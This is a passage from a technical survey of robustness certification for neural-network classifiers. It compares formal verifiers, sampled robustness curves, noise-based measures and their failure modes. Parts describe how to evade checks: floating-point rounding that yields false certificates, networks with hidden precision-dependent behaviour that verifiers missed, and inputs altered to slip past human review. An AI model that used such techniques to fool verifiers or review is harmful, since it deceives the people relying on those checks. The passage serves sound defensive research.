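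The error bound is 0.01 for two classes but 0.51 for ten. The soundness theorem covers only inputs with an approximate score above 0.5. With ten classes, the bound allows an approximate score as low as 0.49 even when the true score is 1, so it cannot guarantee that the theorem applies.

They tested networks of up to 50 neurons on four datasets about people, such as loan applicants and law students. The network for German Credit, which labels applicants as good or bad risks, had counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and was provably robust above 0.75. The other three networks were provably robust above 0.5, and each proof took at most 50 seconds.

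These proofs may be less impressive than they look. In a two-class network, the predicted class scores above 0.5 at every input unless the classes tie. By the chain argument of Ren and colleagues, a network that is robust at all those inputs can hardly change its label as the continuous features vary. The German Credit network may also be nearly constant, since it is 71% accurate and about 70% of the applicants in that dataset are good risks.

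The same method can check pairs that differ in a sensitive attribute. When the attribute was ethnicity, the network for COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, had counterexamples even at a threshold of 0.99. Marabou found a proof at 0.999 after 171 minutes.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, avoid the softmax by using the margin between raw scores. Their tool, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest margin above which no perturbation of a given kind can change the label. It also works on two copies of the network, but encodes them as an optimisation problem. If it runs out of time, it returns a range that contains the answer. It handled networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons. It covers ℓ∞ noise as well as changes such as brightness and rotation.

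The table gives the required margin as a percentage of the largest margin any possible image can produce, averaged over pairs of classes. The last column gives the largest margin of any image in the dataset on the same scale.

| Network | Neurons | ℓ∞ radius | Required margin (%) | Largest in dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, adversarial training | 100 | 0.05 | 57–58 | 73 |
| Digits, adversarial training | 100 | 0.1 | 80–81 | 73 |
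| Digits | 550 | 0.05 | 23–44 | 30 |
| Digits | 550 | 0.1 | 49–59 | 30 |
| Digits | 2,077 | 0.05 | 25 | 42 |
| Clothing | 550 | 0.05 | 30–59 | 46 |

At a radius of 0.1, the required margin is, at least on average, higher than any real image reaches, so the guarantee covers almost none of the images the network would be given. One cause is that the guarantee must hold for every possible image, including meaningless noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that it can't be restricted to meaningful images because nobody has a formal description of them.

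An image can have a confidence score very close to 1 and still not be robust. For the network with 2,077 neurons, the required margin at 0.05 is about 37. A softmax over the raw scores would give an image with that margin a confidence score within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1, yet images with slightly smaller margins can change label. For the adversarially trained network, the required margin is about 1.9, which corresponds to a confidence score between 0.43 and 0.87, depending on the other classes. This contrast fits Wu and colleagues' finding that adversarial training makes scores more informative, though the two networks also differ in size and design.

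### Measuring the radius that goes with a score

A guarantee for the inputs that a network is likely to meet, with a few exceptions allowed, is much easier to obtain. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, get one by sampling:

1. Draw inputs at random from the data.
2. For each one, record its confidence score and its robustness radius, the distance to the nearest input with a different label.
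3. For each score level η, take the smallest radius among the sampled inputs that score at least η.

Suppose five inputs have scores of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, and radii of 0.01, 0.03, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.05. The curve is 0.01 at a score of 0.6, 0.02 at 0.8 and 0.9, and 0.05 at 0.95 and 0.99. A user can look up a new input's score on the curve and read off a radius without analysing the input's neighbourhood. The developer measures the curve separately for each network, so the method doesn't assume that a score of 0.9 corresponds to the same radius on every network.

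With a large enough sample, the curve has a statistical guarantee. In the main setting, at a statistical confidence level of 0.99, fewer than 1% of the inputs that score at least η have a radius below the curve's value at η. This holds for all score levels at once, up to a maximum that slightly more than 1% of inputs exceed. Above that maximum, the sample contains too few inputs for the method to give a radius.

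This setting requires 989,534 inputs. At the highest score level only about 1% of inputs remain, so the sample has to be large enough to reveal any set of violations that makes up 0.01% of all inputs. For a single score level and radius fixed in advance, about 53,000 inputs without a violation would be enough. Covering every combination of level and radius takes about 19 times as many. The required sample size doesn't depend on the size of the network or the image, because the method reduces each input to two numbers.

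The curve can never fall as the score rises, because a higher level leaves fewer inputs from which to take the minimum. It would therefore usually rise even if scores and radii were unrelated. Shuffling the scores among the inputs and redrawing the curve would show how much of the rise reflects a relationship between scores and radii.

The 1% also applies to all inputs at or above a level, not to inputs at exactly that level. If almost all inputs score above 0.99, the exceptions allowed at a level of 0.6 could include every input that scores close to 0.6. Blohm and colleagues address this by also bounding the chance that a new input falls below the curve at its own score. This bound is 0.01% times the number of steps in the curve, so a curve with 60 steps allows up to 0.6% of all inputs to fall below it.

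The meaning of the radius depends on how the developer measures it. For the large sample, Blohm and colleagues used a gradient attack, which gives only upper bounds on the true radii. They also used auto_LiRPA, a bound-propagation tool that returns proven radii. This tool is slower, so they raised the permitted share of exceptions to 5%, which reduced the number of inputs needed to 31,635.

They tested 40 networks that classify digits or CIFAR-10 images, ranging from 39,000 to 9.5 million parameters. Half of the networks were adversarially trained. The longest runs took about five hours on average on a desktop computer, so the method scales far better than proofs about every input. For each run, they built the curve from one set of images and checked it against 10,000 test images. In 211 of 230 runs, the test images were consistent with the guarantee.

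Blohm and colleagues attribute most of the other 19 failures to the way they drew the sample. They didn't have a million fresh images, so they added Gaussian noise to images held out from training. The large samples therefore contain roughly 80 to 100 noisy copies of each image, and these copies may differ from real images. Five of the six failures for one digit network came from a single set of held-out images, and Blohm and colleagues report a similar pattern for a CIFAR-10 network with eight failures. Leaving out both groups of runs, they count 5 failures in 180, or 2.8%, which they consider close to the 1% the theory allows.

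Without that exclusion the rate is 8.3%. However, two of the failures seem to come from too strict a check. For auto_LiRPA, Blohm and colleagues allowed 10 test images below the curve per step, but their own formula gives 25, and both runs would pass at 25. Where the share of exceptions exceeded the 1% limit, it was at most 1.7%. The curve therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to how far this attack has to move a typical test image, but the stated guarantee depends on how well the sample matches the images the network will be given.

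## Where sampled measures and certificates disagree

Every image can have an adversarial example nearby even when a large share of its neighbours are safe. This is how the ordinarily trained ResNet-18 in PRBench could keep its label on almost all random neighbours and still have 0% accuracy under attack.

### What each measure implies about the others

The table covers one classifier, one input x and one ε-ball around x, with neighbours drawn uniformly from the ball. S is the share of neighbours that the classifier gives the same label as x, C is its mean confidence in that label across the neighbours, and p is its confidence in that label at x. Confidence varies continuously with the input, as in ordinary softmax networks.

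| If this holds | Then | Proof or counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Label robustness | S = 1 | No neighbour changes the label. |
| Label robustness | C is at least 1/K, but may be barely higher | The top score is never below the average of the K scores, but it can be almost that low everywhere. |
| Strong classification robustness, η ≥ 0.5 | S = 1 and C > η | The label scores above η at every neighbour, which leaves less than half for the other classes. |
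| Standard robustness | C is within γ of p | No neighbour's score differs from p by more than γ. |
| Standard robustness | S can be close to 0 | With γ = 0.05, the scores can be 0.51 and 0.49 at x and the reverse at almost every neighbour. |
| S = 1 | Label robustness, apart from ties | If another class won at some neighbour, it would also win in a small region around it, so S would be below 1. |
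| S = 0.9999 | No label robustness | One neighbour in 10,000 has another label. |
| S = 0.9999 | The chance of a confident error is at most 0.0001 | Every confident error is an error. |
| C = 0.99 | S ≥ 0.98 | The label scores at most 0.5 where it loses, so S ≥ 2C − 1. |
| C = 0.99 | The lowest score can be close to 0 | 0.5% of neighbours can score close to 0 if the others average 0.995. |
| No confident errors at η = 0.8 | S can be close to 0 | A wrong class can score 0.6 at almost every neighbour. |

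An exact share of 1 is therefore as strong as a label certificate. But a finite sample can show only that the share is close to 1, so adversarial examples may still exist.

### Why a sample misses errors

An ℓ2 ball of radius 1 around a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. If a flat decision boundary lies 0.1 from the centre, an attacker only has to move the input a tenth of the radius to cross it. But the position of a random point in the ball along any one direction has a standard deviation of only 0.018, so the boundary is 5.5 standard deviations away and cuts off about 1.4 in 100 million points in the ball.

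A sample of 100,000 neighbours has a 99.9% chance of containing no error. An error-free sample of this size shows, with 95% statistical confidence, only that the error rate is below 3 in 100,000, a limit about 2,000 times the true rate. Even if it is known to be flat, the boundary can be shown only to be at least 0.07 from the centre. A 95% chance of finding at least one error requires sampling about 220 million neighbours.

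Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate such small probabilities with multi-level splitting. This method keeps the neighbours closest to violating the property, draws new ones near them, and repeats until some violate it. The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each stage, so eight stages that each keep a tenth give an estimate of 1 in 100 million. The method should work well for the flat boundary, where the margin falls steadily, but it could still miss a narrow pocket of errors if the surrounding margins don't fall towards the pocket.

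When Casadio and colleagues sampled neighbours uniformly, 100% satisfied standard robustness and more than 98% satisfied strong classification robustness. But on the baseline networks, the verifier Marabou proved label robustness for at most 1.5% of the test images. They call the sampled results deceptively high and don't discuss them in detail.

These figures are for different properties and different networks, with 100 hidden neurons for sampling and 30 for verification. The difference in property is probably not the main reason for the gap, since Marabou proved standard robustness for even fewer images. A more important difference is that the sampled figure is the share of neighbours that satisfy the property, while the verified figure is the share of images proved to have no violating neighbours. If 1% of the neighbours of every image violated a property, the sampled result would be 99%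 and the verified one 0%. Some images may also be robust even though the verifier did not find a proof.

### What errors in noise imply about nearby errors

A share below 1 does reveal something about the distance to errors. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use a classical result called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Suppose that a classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of x, where μ is below 1/2 and the noise is Gaussian with scale σ. Then at least half of the copies lie within

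σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

of an error. This holds for any classifier, because a half-space is the shape that keeps errors farthest from the typical copy. Any other error region with the same probability has at least as many copies within a given distance.

For example, with σ = 0.1 and errors on 1% of noisy copies, at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of an error. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from x, more than 20 times as far.

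This is also the formula for the certified radius in randomized smoothing, with p = 1 − μ. If 99% of the noisy copies keep the label at σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every input within 0.58 of x, but at least half of the copies are within 0.58 of an input that the base classifier misclassifies.

The inequality doesn't bound the distance from x to an error, because it applies to distances from the noisy copies. In the example with σ = 0.1, almost all the copies lie between 5.3 and 5.8 from x. Suppose the classifier is wrong only at inputs more than 5.71 from x. It then mislabels about 1% of the copies, and half of all the copies are within 0.17 of an error, as the inequality requires, even though the error nearest to x is 5.71 away. Conversely, a very small region of errors right next to x has almost no effect on μ.

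Trained networks often behave more like the half-space. For each image, Ford and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest error that an attack found and the noise scale at which 1% of noisy copies are misclassified. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the two were related almost as they would be for a linear classifier.

For individual images, the distance to an error that the half-space model predicts can differ from the distance an attack finds. For a photograph of a panda, the model predicted an error with the label "miniature poodle" at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any class found an error at 0.024. For one CIFAR-10 image, the model predicted an error at 0.081 and the attack found one at 0.159, though it may have missed closer errors.

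*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) discusses how a small set of errors can lie close to many points in high dimensions, and concludes that this probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate for one norm gives much weaker protection under another. An ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 for a CIFAR-10 image covers ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.5/√3072 = 0.009, or about 2.3 brightness levels out of 255. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius 8/255 likewise covers ℓ2 changes only up to 8/255, because an attacker could put a larger change into a single entry. *Position* gives the general conversion and warns that rotations and shifts of an image are unlikely to be covered.

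The radius is also hard to interpret by itself. As the paper notes, a ball of radius 2 might contain every other image in one dataset and none in another. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, argues that margins, certificates and attack success rates each capture only one aspect of robustness. Huang studies how the share of the data that a perturbation could push across the decision boundary grows with the size of the perturbation. This avoids choosing a single radius, but the exact distances to the boundary are usually too hard to compute for a deep network.

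The number of undecided queries depends on the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues report that the winner of the 2025 competition's regular track settled 2,575 queries, while NNV settled 1,101 despite entering 15 of the 16 benchmarks. A missing certificate may therefore be due more to the choice of verifier than to the network.

Some inputs lack a correct certificate because their true label is uncertain. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) shows a picture that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. No classifier can always be right about such images, and requiring robustness extends the problem to nearby images. Zhang and Sun estimate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%, compared with 62.84% for the best method in 2023. This limit seems low for small radii, since people would rarely relabel a photograph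 after a change too faint to see. It also relies on an estimate of how much the classes overlap.

A certificate does not show that the label is correct, and an attacker may already have altered the certified input. *Position* concludes that the existence of a certificate provides no information about whether an attack has taken place. But a certificate is more useful if the attacker's limit is known. Suppose that an attacker can move an input by at most 0.2, and the input that arrives has a certified radius of 0.3. The original input lies inside the certified ball, so it had the same label, and any attack did not change that label. *Position* accepts this, and also recommends showing certificates only to trusted users, because an attacker can use the radius to rule out places to search.

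### Rounding errors

Murray's false certificates for ordinary networks occurred only at tiny radii. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, found false certificates at much larger radii, with counterexamples just inside the edge of the certified ball. They perturbed an input towards the decision boundary by the certified radius, then tested other perturbations that differed from that one only in their last digits. If any of these changed the label without exceeding the radius, the certificate was false.

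The attack succeeded more than 50% of the time on random linear classifiers, up to 23% on a linear classifier of handwritten digits and up to 15% on a neural network. These figures are based on perturbation lengths computed with ordinary floating-point software, which can round them down. When the true length had to be within the radius, the success rates were lower but still above zero.

An error in the thirteenth decimal place of a radius would rarely matter outside an attack like this. Subtracting a small constant from every radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the rounding error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues report that attacks are still possible after subtracting 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and upper bound through each calculation, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up, so the reported radius cannot exceed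 the true one.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) argues that a verifier provides no safety guarantee against malicious inputs or networks unless it models rounding correctly or conservatively. Even careful rounding inside the verifier may not be enough, because the deployed network may add the same numbers in a different order. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that depends on the numerical precision or the order of additions. One was 98.11% accurate at one precision and 0.11% accurate at another, and every verifier they tested missed at least some of the hidden behaviour. As with Murray's altered classifier, this mainly matters when the weights come from an untrusted source.

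Counterexamples have the same problem. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could violate a property on one machine but not on another, so they also scored the tools with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ for violations. Excluding SobolBox, the number of results marked as incorrect or missing a valid counterexample rose from 7 to 58.

Checking the program that actually runs would avoid the mismatch, but current tools are not ready. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the tools were right on 11% and wrong on 3%, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong. They were inconclusive on the rest.

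### Choosing a measure for the purpose

For random faults, such as sensor noise, the share of neighbours that keep the label is usually the most useful measure, because it predicts how often a fault will change the output. With the flat boundary 0.1 from the centre, a certificate can extend no farther than 0.1, but noise drawn uniformly from the unit ball would change the label only about once in 73 million readings.

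Requiring a classifier to tolerate a high share of perturbations is also less demanding than requiring it to tolerate all of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that for some learning problems, a classifier can tolerate all but a tiny share of perturbations with almost no loss of accuracy and no extra training data, whereas tolerating every perturbation can lower accuracy and require arbitrarily more data. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) finds that overlap between classes still limits robustness to a high share of perturbations, but this limit corresponds to the one for worst-case robustness in a much smaller neighbourhood.

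The argument for using a certificate even against random faults is that the noise distribution may be unknown. A scratched lens or badly calibrated sensor can shift every input in the same direction. A certificate covers any such fault within its radius, while a sampled estimate based on the wrong noise distribution may be badly wrong. Estimating the probability of very rare failures by sampling also requires either a huge sample or an assumption about the tail of the distribution, such as RoMA's use of a normal curve.

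A certificate is the better choice against a deliberate attacker, who will look for the one bad neighbour in 73 million. Averages over inputs can be misleading for the same reason. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that 90% robust accuracy gives no information about the samples that are easiest to attack. Certified accuracy has this weakness too. Mu and Lim observe that it estimates the probability that a random input has a certificate, but an attacker can choose an input without one. A system can avoid this problem by abstaining whenever it cannot certify an input, as GloRo networks do.

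Sampling can still expose a weak defence. Ford and colleagues argue that a classifier that makes errors in random noise is not secure, and testing in noise takes much less computation than testing worst-case robustness. They tested several published defences that had only made it harder for attacks to use gradients, and found that none improved performance in Gaussian noise. The test can also miss a good defence, because adversarial training made one digit classifier more robust to small perturbations without improving its performance in noise.

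The main argument against certifying everything is the amount of computation it takes. Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend certification for safety- or security-critical uses and less computationally demanding diagnostic methods elsewhere. *Position* considers the argument that partial protection is better than none, and replies that people who are promised a guarantee may neglect other safeguards. That risk seems a good reason to state the norm and radius clearly, but a weak reason to do without the certificate.

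Confidence matters as well as the label when deciding whether to hand a case to a person. A classifier that scores 0.55 everywhere has an unlimited certified radius, but its predictions may still need review. *Position* argues instead that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable signal that certification currently provides. A system could send every uncertified input to a person, but this may require a lot of work. The CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 66.04% would send up to 34% of its test images for review.

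The best confidence measure depends on whether someone might alter an input to avoid human review. In the running example, x has a score of 0.881, so it passes a rule that sends predictions below 0.8 to a person for review. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25, the mean confidence is 0.84, which also passes. But if an attacker may have moved the input by up to 0.25 before it arrived, the original lies somewhere in the ball of radius 0.25 around x. The score in that ball can be as low as 0.731, so the original might have gone to review. Only a rule based on the lowest score in the ball guards against this.

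That rule sends more genuine cases to review and requires a verifier or a Lipschitz bound that works for the network. Mean confidence is much easier to estimate, since its standard error with 400 noisy copies is at most 0.025 for any classifier. Both measures require calibrated scores.
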